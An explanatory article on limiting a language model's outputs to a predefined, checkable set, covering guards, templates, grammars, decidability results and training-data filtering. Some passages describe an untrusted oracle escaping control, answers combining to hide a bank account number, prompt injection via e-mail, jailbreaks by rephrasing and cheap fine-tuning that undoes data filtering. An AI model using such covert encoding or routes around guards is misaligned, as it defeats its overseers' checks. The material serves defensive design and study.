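# Restricting a language model's outputs to a predefined, checkable set: where in the pipeline to do it

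## What it means to limit a model to outputs that can be checked

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and in principle it can produce any text. That freedom is useful in a writing assistant but a liability in a program that answers the public for a government office or sends commands to other software, because nobody can read every output before someone relies on it. One remedy is to define in advance which outputs the program may produce, in a form that lets a second program check whether a given output is among them, and then ensure that the system releases only those outputs. Engineers can impose this restriction at several points, from the choice of training text to a last check of the finished answer, and what they can guarantee depends a good deal on the point they choose.

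### How a language model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

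The textbook illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. After the words "So long and thanks for", the tokens "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the token to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end. A chat program works the same way, with the model continuing a text that consists of the operator's instructions followed by the user's question.

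This procedure doesn't rule out any string. The exponential of a number is never zero, so softmax gives no word a probability of zero, as *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) points out. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, and the probability of stopping there. These are all positive, so their product is too. Twenty tokens with a probability of one in a thousand each have a joint probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, which is tiny but not zero. Jurafsky and Martin note that rare tokens are collectively likely enough that plain sampling produces odd sentences fairly often.

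For that reason operators usually sharpen the distribution by dividing every score by a "temperature" below one before softmax. In the four-token example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95. The probabilities of the last two tokens round to zero, though "that" still has a chance of about 4 in 100 million. Some operators always take the most probable token, or draw only from the few most probable ones, which makes many strings impossible for a given request. But those strings depend on the request and the scores, and nobody chose them beforehand, so the operator can't be sure that any particular unwanted output is excluded.

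Softmax gives every string some probability, which is the main difficulty for a system that must never produce certain strings. Researchers once had to adjust their models to get this property. Early language models estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in a body of text, so "Moby read a book" could get a probability of zero simply because the text lacked one of its word pairs. These models were mainly used for speech recognition, and *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* explains that a zero there guarantees an error whenever somebody speaks the sentence. Researchers therefore adjusted the counts to leave every string some probability.

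### The permitted set and the programs that check it

Suppose members of the public can write to a benefits office's assistant in their own words, but the assistant can reply in only three ways. It can give one of 60 answers that staff have written and approved, on topics such as opening hours or which documents to bring. It can fill in a booking form with one of 3 offices, one of 20 dates and one of 8 times, which allows 3 × 20 × 8 = 480 different completed forms. Or it can send a standard message saying that a person will reply. The assistant therefore has 60 + 480 + 1 = 541 possible outputs.

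Those 541 outputs are the assistant's *permitted set*, meaning the outputs that a system may produce, as decided before anyone uses it. A *membership test* is a program that checks whether any given output is in the permitted set. Here the test can simply compare the output character by character with the 541 entries. If the approved answer reads "The office opens at 9 a.m." and the model produces "We open at nine", the output fails, even though it gives a claimant the same information. Larger sets need more sophisticated tests. A set is *decidable* if some program can always halt with the right answer about whether an output is in it, and some sets are not decidable.

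The checking program often only approximates the set its designers intend, and it can err in two directions. A *sound check* blocks every forbidden output but may also block permitted ones. A *permissive check* passes every permitted output but may also pass forbidden ones. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with Java, whose newer versions still accept older programs. If the goal is valid Java 25, a checker that covers only Java 8 is sound because everything it passes is valid, but it rejects every program that uses a newer feature. If the goal is valid Java 8, a checker for Java 25 is permissive because it passes every valid Java 8 program, along with some programs that a Java 8 compiler would reject.

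The names for these two properties vary. Biagiola and colleagues use "complete" instead of "permissive", as does *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for restricting what language models generate. *ChopChop* applies the terms to the whole generating procedure, which is sound if every string it returns satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can return every satisfying string with nonzero probability. The idea is older than language models. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), which deals with monitors that supervise a running program, requires soundness and "transparency", meaning that the monitor must leave behaviour that already obeys the rule unchanged or replace it with something equivalent. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) establishes both properties for diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right.

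A check that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive, but both are useless. Anyone who claims that a check is sound should therefore also report its *false rejection rate*, the share of acceptable outputs that it blocks. The benefits office's lookup among 541 entries is both sound and permissive. Biagiola and colleagues consider that combination unrealistic for programming languages with complex type systems. They argue that designers who must choose should put soundness first, because only a sound check ensures that every output it passes satisfies the constraints. That seems right wherever a forbidden output does harm. Where the worst case is a badly formatted reply that somebody has to redo, a permissive check may be the better choice.

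A permitted set with a perfect test can still be of little use to the people who write in if it lacks good answers to their requests. *Coverage* is the share of real requests for which the permitted set contains a good answer. If 850 of every 1,000 messages to the benefits office have a good answer among the 541, coverage is 85%. If the office counts "a person will reply" as a good answer to everything, coverage is 100% by definition and the figure is meaningless. It makes more sense to count that message only where the claimant needs a person.

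### Unlikely to leave the set, or unable to

People who describe a restricted system tend to conflate two claims. The first is that the model is unlikely to produce an output outside the permitted set, meaning that the probability of such an output is below some small number for requests like those the testers tried. The second is that the system cannot produce one, meaning that the probability is zero for every request. The claims differ in both the probability and the range of requests they cover, and the difference in range may matter more in practice.

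Suppose the benefits assistant leaves its set once in 100,000 replies, and sends 200,000 replies a year. On average it will send two forbidden replies a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. That may be tolerable if the result is a misworded sentence about parking. But the rate is an average over ordinary claimants' requests. Someone who wants a forbidden reply will keep trying different requests until one works, and the rate is a poor guide to how long that takes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that users can sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and finds that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts".

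Even a lot of the right training may not bring the probability of outputs outside the set to zero, as a small technical case suggests. Most strings can be split into tokens in more than one way: "the" may be a single token, or "t" followed by "he". The tokeniser, the program that splits text for training, always splits a given string in the same way, so the alternative splits never occur in the training data, however large it grows. A program can check exactly whether a split is the tokeniser's own by joining the tokens back into text, running the tokeniser again and comparing the results. The training data therefore lies entirely inside a checkable set. Yet *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained on such data gives some probability to every alternative split, and that the short string "Hello, world" has hundreds of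 them. The paper reaches zero only by changing the sampling procedure or the formula that produces the model's probabilities.

A claim that an output is impossible is usually about the system, of which the model is only one part. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. A model that gives every string some probability can be part of a system that never releases a forbidden string, provided that another component blocks such strings.

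*ChopChop* proves in about a line that its procedure is sound if the check is, because the procedure returns only outputs that pass the check. The guarantee that a model cannot act outside the set holds only if the code works as intended, the set is the one the office meant, and every route to the outside runs through the check. If the benefits assistant can also send e-mail through an unchecked tool, it is no longer limited to 541 actions.

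### In the set, correct, safe

A claimant asks for a Tuesday appointment at the northern office, and the assistant fills in the form for Thursday at the southern one. The form is one of the 480, so it passes the membership test. This is a *valid but wrong answer*, an output that is in the permitted set but is wrong for the request. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives a real example from a test in which a small language model had to produce calendar entries with a required set of fields. Asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but set the duration to 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept the entry and book the wrong meeting. Larger models may make this mistake less often, but the check cannot catch it in a model of any size, because 180 minutes could be the right duration for another request.

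Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about training exercises that reward a model for meeting formal requirements. One of their sample prompts asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda and requires the reply to contain one of three exact phrases, which amount to yes, no and maybe. A program can instantly verify that the reply contains one of the phrases, but all three pass, so the check doesn't test whether the answer is correct.

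An output's safety is also separate from its correctness. Sending opening hours to someone who asked about parking is wrong but harmless, while a true statement about another claimant's payments would be a serious breach of privacy. The permitted set prevents that breach because none of its 60 sentences makes such a statement, and this is the kind of protection a short list provides best. The set doesn't prevent other harms, such as when an approved answer about a deadline was right in January but causes someone to lose a payment in April, after the rules have changed. Each of the 480 booking forms is also harmless alone, but an assistant that files all of them leaves the office with no appointments to give. The set's safety depends on the judgement of the staff, who approved each entry separately and without seeing the claimant's message.

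### The four places where a restriction can act

*How do we constrain the behavior of LLMs?*, a chapter from the technical publisher Manning, lists four places to intervene: the training data, the model's initial training, its later fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, and code that intercepts the outputs. A slightly different grouping is more useful for judging what each place can guarantee. Initial training and fine-tuning belong together because both adjust the same numbers inside the model. Interception covers two different techniques, one applied to each token as the software draws it and the other to the finished text.

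The first place to restrict outputs is the **training data**. Developers can select or rewrite the examples so that every answer comes from the permitted set.

The next stage is **the model itself**, which developers can change in three ways, together called "model programming". They can adjust its weights (the numbers learned in training), put instructions before every request, or replace its output layer (the last part of the network, which produces the scores) with one that scores only permitted outputs.

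**During generation**, the sampling software can apply a *token mask*, which at each step gives zero probability to any token that cannot lead to a permitted output. The mask does not change the model's weights.

Last, a program can run the membership test on the **finished output**, before a person reads it or other software acts on it. If the output fails, the benefits office can have the model try again or send the message saying that a person will reply, which is one of the 541.

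## Writing down the permitted set

Somebody has to define the permitted set before a model can be restricted at any of the four places. They can list the outputs, write templates with gaps to fill in, give rules that generate the outputs, or write a program that accepts some outputs and rejects others. Each method is more expressive than the one before it, but lets people read less of what they are approving.

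### Lists and templates

Staff can read every entry on a fixed list before the system goes into service. The benefits office's 60 approved answers, for example, take five hours to read at five minutes each, and a lawyer can reread them all in a day.

Designers often let a model write freely when the list of permitted outputs has no suitable answer. *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health*, a review, describes QuitBot, an app for people giving up smoking. QuitBot answers from a library of scripted questions and answers, but it passes any question outside the library to a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model, which can reply with any string. The review also covers Wysa, a mental-health app in which language models select or phrase replies from a large library of material vetted by clinicians. Replies stay within the library only when the model selects them, because the clinicians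 approved the original wording and nobody has reviewed the new wording.

A template is a fixed text with slots. The booking form has slots for the office, the date and the time, so staff can read the form once and then check 31 values (3 offices, 20 dates and 8 times) instead of reading 480 completed forms. This check misses invalid combinations of approved values. If the northern office closes on Wednesday afternoons, a form that books it for 3 p.m. on a Wednesday is wrong even though each value is approved. Staff can catch such errors by generating all 480 forms and comparing them with the opening hours, but this is impractical for a template with ten slots of 20 values each, which has about ten trillion completed versions.

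Language models can help write templates without helping to choose between them. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* describes a service whose developers drafted message templates with language models, then revised them with clinicians and telemedicine staff. Predefined rules trigger a message when, for example, a patient misses a measurement or has an abnormal blood pressure reading.

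*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter use of templates for assistants that handle untrusted text such as e-mail. The templates mix ordinary tokens with variable tokens, which only point to content stored elsewhere. One example reduces an incoming e-mail to a meeting request with slots for the sender, date, time and topic. A classifier, which may itself be a language model, picks the template that fits best. The stored content can then go straight to a tool such as a calendar, which, unlike a language model, would not follow instructions written in English. Because the collection of templates is small, designers can test how each one affects whatever receives it, regardless of what the slots contain.

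Glukhov and colleagues suggest finding the templates by clustering records of past requests. An office could use the same records to estimate the templates' coverage. If the designers also restrict requests to templates and make the model deterministic, they can replace the model with a lookup table, which removes its vulnerabilities altogether. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the table would be far less useful than a language model.

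### Slots that accept free text

Separating the template from its contents protects the system only if the contents can't mislead whatever reads them, and they can mislead people. If the benefits office adds the template "Your adviser has left a note: [note]" and lets the model write the note, the permitted set includes every string that starts with those six words.

Businesses in India register templates for commercial text messages, with variable parts for details such as links and telephone numbers. TRAI (2025), the country's telecoms regulator, reported that fraudsters had routinely put malicious links, app downloads and call-back numbers into these parts of approved templates. The templates did not state what each variable was for, so the networks had nothing to check the contents against and did not detect the fraud.

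TRAI's *Direction* (2025) addresses the problem by giving each slot a type. Links and call-back numbers must match ones that the sender has registered. A numeric slot accepts only digits, an e-mail slot accepts anything in the form of an e-mail address, and an alphanumeric slot, for things like booking references, accepts up to 40 characters. For the first 60 days of checking, the networks could still deliver messages that failed, while recording the faults. After that, they had to reject those messages. TRAI had ordered similar measures in 2023 and noted in the new direction that the networks had not implemented them.

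The slots for links and call-back numbers now accept only values from short lists, which people can vet. The other slot types restrict only the form of their contents, so an e-mail slot accepts a fraudster's address and a numeric slot accepts a telephone number. A slot of forty letters and digits allows about 5 × 10⁷¹ strings, including some that begin REPLYWITHYOURPINTOKEEPYOURPAYMENT. For a booking reference, it would be safer to look the value up in the sender's own records than to check its format.

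### Patterns, grammars and checkers

A regular expression describes a set of strings by a pattern. For example, "two capital letters followed by six digits" describes 676 million reference numbers. A grammar can also describe structures that nest inside each other. Suppose the benefits assistant may search the office's guidance with queries such as "housing AND (rent OR mortgage)". A query can be an approved keyword, two queries joined by AND or OR, or a query in brackets. These three rules generate infinitely many queries, and a program can always decide whether a string is one of them. Staff can vet each keyword and rule and read a sample of the queries, but they can't read them all, and they may not notice that the rules permit a query long enough to stall the database.

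*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) advises designers of network software to use the least expressive input language that meets their needs. The advice applies equally to a model's outputs when other software reads them. One reason the paper gives is that the program that checks a string and the program that acts on it usually interpret it separately, and may disagree. In the paper's example, when a certificate used to prove a website's identity contained several names, the widely used OpenSSL library returned only the first, while the Firefox browser accepted them all. An attacker's certificate could therefore pass inspection under one name and be used for another. A program can decide whether two descriptions define the same set if they are written as regular expressions or the simpler grammars, but no program can do this in every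 case for more expressive grammars.

Sassaman and colleagues also discuss SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Its grammar was once fairly simple, but the later addition of recursive queries made it able to express any computation. They recommend defining the small subset of SQL that an application needs and generating the checking program from that subset's grammar, rather than trying to filter out dangerous queries. The benefits assistant might need only one form of query, which looks up a claimant's next appointment.

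The most expressive way to define a permitted set is to write a checker and permit whatever it accepts. A checker might test whether a piece of code compiles, whether the amounts in a payment statement add up, or whether a proof supplied with the output is valid. The set is decidable as long as the checker always halts. People can vet only the checker's code and its verdicts on examples, and they may learn little about the set as a whole from either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if there are infinitely many forbidden outputs, no program can determine from an arbitrary checker's code whether that checker is sound. Engineers can still prove particular checkers sound, and they have the best chance with checkers they wrote with such a proof in mind.

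### Rules about meaning

Officials are more likely to write that the assistant must not mislead claimants or help anyone commit fraud than to write a grammar. Glukhov and colleagues call such rules semantic, because they concern what an output means or does. A ban on listed slurs is syntactic, because it concerns only the characters. A program can easily apply a syntactic ban, but users can easily get around it, for instance by misspelling a word. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prefer to define the permitted outputs, as their templates do, rather than the forbidden content.

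Semantic rules have a more basic problem, which is clearest when the output is a program. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P, does nothing else until P finishes, and then deletes a file. The second program deletes the file exactly when P halts, so a checker that could always determine whether a program will delete a file could also determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Since language models can write programs, Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no check can reliably enforce a semantic rule on everything the models write.

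Rice's theorem assumes unlimited program length and memory, but Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't. If a model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, and the user can decode it, then any harmless-looking string might encode a forbidden one. A check that judges outputs by what the reader can recover from them, without access to the encoding, must then block everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can carry out any encoding without mistakes, which was unrealistic in 2023 but is less so now that models can run code. As Amer and colleagues point out, it also depends on defining forbidden outputs by what the reader can recover. If the rule is instead a fixed set of strings, a program can check whether an output is in the set regardless of how the reader interprets it, though this alone doesn't make the strings harmless.

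### When a perfect check is possible

Amer and colleagues consider a model that can produce every finite string, given some prompt and some sequence of random choices. A *guard* is a program that always halts and, given a prompt and an output, either blocks or passes the output. A guard is *exact* if it is both sound and permissive. They prove that some guard is exact when the forbidden outputs form a decidable set, and that otherwise none is.

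Half of the proof is immediate. If a program decides which outputs are forbidden, the guard can run it and block accordingly. For the other half, suppose that an exact guard exists. To find out whether a given string is forbidden, go through all pairs of a prompt and a sequence of random choices, in a fixed order, until the model produces that string. The search must end, because the model can produce every string. Then give the guard the string and the prompt that produced it. Since the guard is exact, its answer is correct, so the search and the guard together form a program that decides the forbidden set.

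If the forbidden set is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs. Suppose a guard misclassified only 1,000. A program that combined the guard with a list of 1,000 corrections would then always give the right answer, which contradicts undecidability. Nobody needs to know which 1,000 strings belong on the list, because the contradiction requires only that such a program exist. If the guard is sound, all of its errors are permitted outputs that it blocks.

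The theorem applies to some rules that sound modest. For example, no exact guard can pass all true statements about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers while blocking the false ones. If the statements involve only addition, truth is decidable and an exact guard exists. The rule "Do not mislead claimants" does not define a set of strings until somebody specifies which ones count as misleading, so until then it is neither decidable nor undecidable.

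Amer and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result that matter in practice. Real systems cap the length of their outputs, so there are only finitely many forbidden outputs and some exact guard exists, even if it is only a gigantic list. But with 26 letters and a space there are about 10²⁸⁶ strings of 200 characters, and for an undecidable rule no general procedure can produce the right guard from the length limit. Knowing that an exact guard exists therefore may not help the benefits office build one.

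A guard can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still rarely be wrong in practice. Some finite collection of outputs accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A guard that passes the permitted members of this collection and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than once in 1,000 replies. Such a guard exists for every rule, decidable or not. It is a fixed list, but people would have to judge which outputs belong on it, because no single program can do so for every rule. This is feasible where the same few answers recur, as at a benefits office, but not where a model writes a new paragraph each time.

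A low average error is also weak evidence that a guard will stop attackers. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least the product of the share of uses by attackers, their chance of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and the smallest loss that such an output causes. A sound guard reduces the attackers' chance to zero. But if one use in 10,000 is by an attacker, and attackers succeed half the time and do at least £10,000 of damage with each success, the loss averages at least 50 pence per use, however well the guard works for everyone else.

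Restricting the outputs can also make a semantic rule decidable. If every program a model writes must halt within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a checker can run the program on a given input for that many steps and record what it does. Rules about the program's layout don't help unless they also limit what it can compute. If a monitor can stop every action of a running program before it takes effect, the monitor can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions.

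The theorem is no obstacle to the benefits office, because the office has never tried to permit every acceptable reply. Coverage, rather than the number of strings outside the set, measures what the office loses in practice, because claimants would miss almost none of those strings.

### Safe answers that are unsafe together

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes short lists of answers as a way to use completely untrusted AI systems. It considers an "oracle", a system that can act on the world only by answering questions. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it earns its highest reward by escaping human control, and that at least one possible answer would lead its operators to release it. A "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose its answers only from a list L that contains no such answer. L may include a blank, which means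 giving no answer.

In one example, L is a list of companies, and the oracle must choose the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If L contains n companies and the oracle's choice ranks r-th, the reward is (n − r)/(n − 1). With 101 companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the 51st and 0 for the last. The operators don't need to understand how the oracle chose, because they can measure how well it did from the share prices at the end of the week.

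Some questions are unsuitable even when every answer on the list is harmless. Investors who hear an oracle's answer about a share price may buy the shares and push up the price, so that the oracle causes the result instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer would be the same if the oracle had given no answer.

The reward must also depend only on the next answer. A system rewarded over many answers could give a series that is dangerous as a whole although each answer is safe alone. The same can happen with separate oracles. Suppose the operators are confident that no 5-bit message, which can distinguish 32 answers, can be dangerous. Their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't verify the first half before they ask for the second,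 each oracle can supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. A pair of answers in L × L may therefore be dangerous even if every answer in L is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose dividing a question only into parts that the operators can verify and reward one at a time.

Their oracle is an extreme assumption, but combinations of outputs can cause trouble without any intent by the system. The assistant that books all 480 appointments is one example. Another is a user who asks for several harmless things in separate conversations and assembles them into something the operator would never have released. Glukhov and colleagues point out that checking outputs individually can't prevent this, because each one is permitted. But the user has to know how the pieces fit together, which is sometimes the hard part. For example, a system that will supply any letter of the alphabet doesn't reveal a secret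 to someone who would already have to know it to ask for the right letters.

The benefits assistant's small set limits how much it can convey. One choice among 541 outputs carries at most log₂ 541 ≈ 9.1 bits, and ten replies carry at most about 91 bits. A single free-text reply of 250 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry up to about 3,900 bits. Even so, three replies from the small set can form more than 158 million sequences, enough to cover all 100 million possible eight-digit bank account numbers. If the model had access to an account number and chose its replies using a code the recipient knew, three approved sentences about parking and opening hours could in principle reveal the number. Glukhov and colleagues argue that any system with two or more permitted outputs can in principle convey anything, given enough replies and a model able to do the encoding.

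These figures are upper bounds, and ordinary use falls far below them. They are still a reason to limit how many replies one person can get and what data the model can read while choosing them, as well as the wording of each reply. An assistant without access to account numbers can't encode one in its replies. Vetting every combination of replies soon becomes impractical. There are 541 × 541 = 292,681 ordered pairs, and at a minute each they would take one person nearly three years of full-time work. For longer sequences, the office has to rely on rules that a program can apply to the whole record, such as one booking per claimant.

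### What the set leaves out, and who decides

Suppose a claimant tells the assistant that someone phoned, said he was from the benefits office, and asked for her bank details. None of the 60 permitted answers deals with fraud, so the assistant tells her that a person will reply. By the time someone does, she may have lost her money. The assistant released only permitted outputs, but the set had no answer warning her about fraud.

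Amer and colleagues argue that every safety assessment should include this kind of harm. A restriction could withhold a warning, a remedy or even the argument that would have exposed a flaw in the restriction, though they don't claim that any particular filter has done so. They see no reason to assume that wrongly blocking an output is harmless, and they note that telling users about a filter does not tell them what it withheld.

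They connect the point to their theorem by supposing that a sound guard must also pass every permitted output whose absence could hurt someone, whichever output that turns out to be. The guard must then pass all permitted outputs, which makes it exact, and an exact guard is impossible for an undecidable rule on a model that can produce any string. They acknowledge that a weaker guarantee is possible. The claimant above needs one adequate warning about fraud, not every possible wording of it, and the theorem doesn't rule out a guard that always leaves at least one good output for each need. Coverage measures something close to this weaker goal, but it counts all requests equally, so an office with 85% coverage can't tell from that figure whether the other 15% of requests are about parking or fraud.

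Someone has to notice the gap and have the authority to fill it. Amer and colleagues separate choosing a rule from enforcing it, because perfect enforcement doesn't show that the rule was a good one. They also say an overseer needs enough information, time and authority to question the rule or suspend the system. Each week, someone at the benefits office could review every message that received the standard reply and add any missing answers the same day.

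The people who choose the rule may also have bad motives. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods that stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions can suppress historical facts and political opinions equally well. They find cases of political use for training-data filtering, later training on preferred answers, and controls on the running system. According to press reports they cite, China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Private companies can do the same, and Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok to suit his own views.

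They consider alignment research necessary for preventing serious harm and don't want it to stop. They call for disclosure of how developers align their models, tests for suppressed information that outsiders can run without the developer's help, and enough competing models that users can switch. They also discuss a libertarian view that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, are a kind of insurance against censorship, much as VPNs let people get around national firewalls. A fixed permitted set removes that insurance. The benefits assistant has 541 permitted outputs, and no rewording of a request will produce another. The censorship objection is therefore stronger against a restriction that works perfectly than against the imperfect ones that Ball and Hackemann describe.

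Narrow sets have a good defence, part of which comes from a 1975 paper on computer security (reproduced for a university course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). In it, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They expected people to notice a mistake in a list of permissions quickly, because it tends to refuse something legitimate, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, perhaps unnoticed. They also wanted the design to be public so that many reviewers, including sceptical users, could examine it.

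Their confidence that wrongful refusals will be noticed is more justified for file permissions than for advice. An employee who can't open a file knows that the file exists, but a claimant who gets no answer about fraud may not know that the office could have warned her. Their argument for openness is stronger here. Anyone can read 60 published answers in an afternoon, whereas a reader can learn nothing from a model's weights, and its instructions are often secret. The office might well prefer claimants not to know how to appeal against a decision, but if it leaves that out, a welfare charity can spot the omission in the list and publicise it.

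The reply also depends on the assistant having a narrow job. A claimant can still telephone, ask the charity or use another chatbot, so the office's list limits only what she can learn from this one service. That is no longer true when a government imposes a permitted set on the general-purpose assistants that millions of people use for information. Publishing such a list would make the censorship easier to see, but would not help people who have no other assistant to ask.

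## Restricting through the training data

The earliest place to restrict a model is its training data. Developers can train a model from scratch only on text from the wanted domain, or they can filter a general corpus to remove what they don't want it to learn. Both methods change what the model knows without limiting which strings it can produce.

### Training only on the wanted domain

The benefits office's 541 approved outputs are far too little text to teach a model English. Domain-only training needs a domain with billions of words in it, and several research groups have used text written before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of Polish from before 1918, lists a number of models trained this way. One series, TiMaGPT, consists of twelve English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, so that a model used for forecasting cannot have been trained on text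 about the events it has to forecast. Such models have to be trained from scratch because, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out in describing a model of classical Chinese, a modern model further trained on old books has no real cutoff.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They also built the tokeniser from the old texts, to keep modern vocabulary out. To teach the model to answer questions, they used answers drawn from the same texts. A program discarded any answer containing a word that was neither in the source passage nor on a short list of words such as "the" and "this", with small allowances for word endings and scanning errors.

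They then asked the model about 1,744 historical events. By the looser of their two standards, it gave some correct information about 20.3% of the events up to 1913 and 0.6% of the later ones, or about seven events. Two of these leaks, concerning the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, came from journals and other serials that had started before 1913, because the filter had assigned every volume the date of the first. The low figure for later events is also partly due to the model's poor recall, since it gave no correct information about four-fifths of the events up to 1913.

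The restriction greatly reduced the model's general ability. On an easy school science test where guessing scores about 25%, the model scored 43.3%, compared with 77.4% for a smaller modern model and 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Unfamiliar modern English explains some of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, of common sense, in nineteenth-century prose, their model's score rose from 36% to 40% and the modern model's fell from 66% to 54%, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 14. Much of the rest is probably because the model was trained on only 54 billion tokens, which is not much for its size.

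A weak model trained only on text from its domain would be a poor choice for talking to the public for most purposes, but it can still be useful for judging another model's drafts, as in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025).

### Filtering a general corpus

Developers can instead keep most of the general text and remove one subject. They first label the corpus, usually with a classifier that scores how likely each document is to concern that subject. They then choose a threshold and remove every document that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the unwanted text but also removes more text about other subjects. Developers train a new model from scratch on what is left, then compare its performance on the removed subject and on everything else with that of a model trained on the full corpus.

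In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered weapons-related biology out of the training data. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised corpus used at the end of training. A weaker version passed the flagged documents in the smaller corpus to a classifier, which removed only about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training did. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

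O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public multiple-choice exam of harmless questions on neighbouring topics. A model can get 46% on this exam by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they never showed the model the choices side by side, and instead compared the probabilities it gave to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects.

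Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further. In earlier work, safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training but had no effect on the filtered models. This makes sense if safeguards added after training only hide knowledge that is still in the weights. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

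Teaching a model the filtered-out material is not expensive, though, for someone who already has the right text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on one high-end processor and costs around $50. In their own experiments, which used protein models instead of language models, they filtered out viral proteins and could restore the lost ability for at most about $80. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the main obstacle, and note that their dataset and its exams cost over $200,000 to make. This obstacle gives more protection for weapons, where expert knowledge is scarce, than for medicine, where anyone can download thousands of papers.

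O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the training text, hoping to make the subject even harder to learn. This hardly helped, and the models' scores on the dangerous topics often went up. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### Removing documents or removing tokens

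A document about farming may contain one sentence about a disease. Developers who want to exclude the disease must either remove the whole document, including the information about farming, or let the model train on that sentence. A model can learn from even such small fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from English training documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French.

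In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of the related subject of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, including ordinary words in medical phrases, such as "insert" in "insert the catheter". They then either left the marked tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. Replacing them is stricter, but it leaves gaps in the sentences the model learns from.

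For the same loss of ability in medicine, removing tokens reduced a model's ability in biology less than removing documents did. With token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both kinds of filter brought scores on medical licensing exams down to near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and did not affect other subjects.

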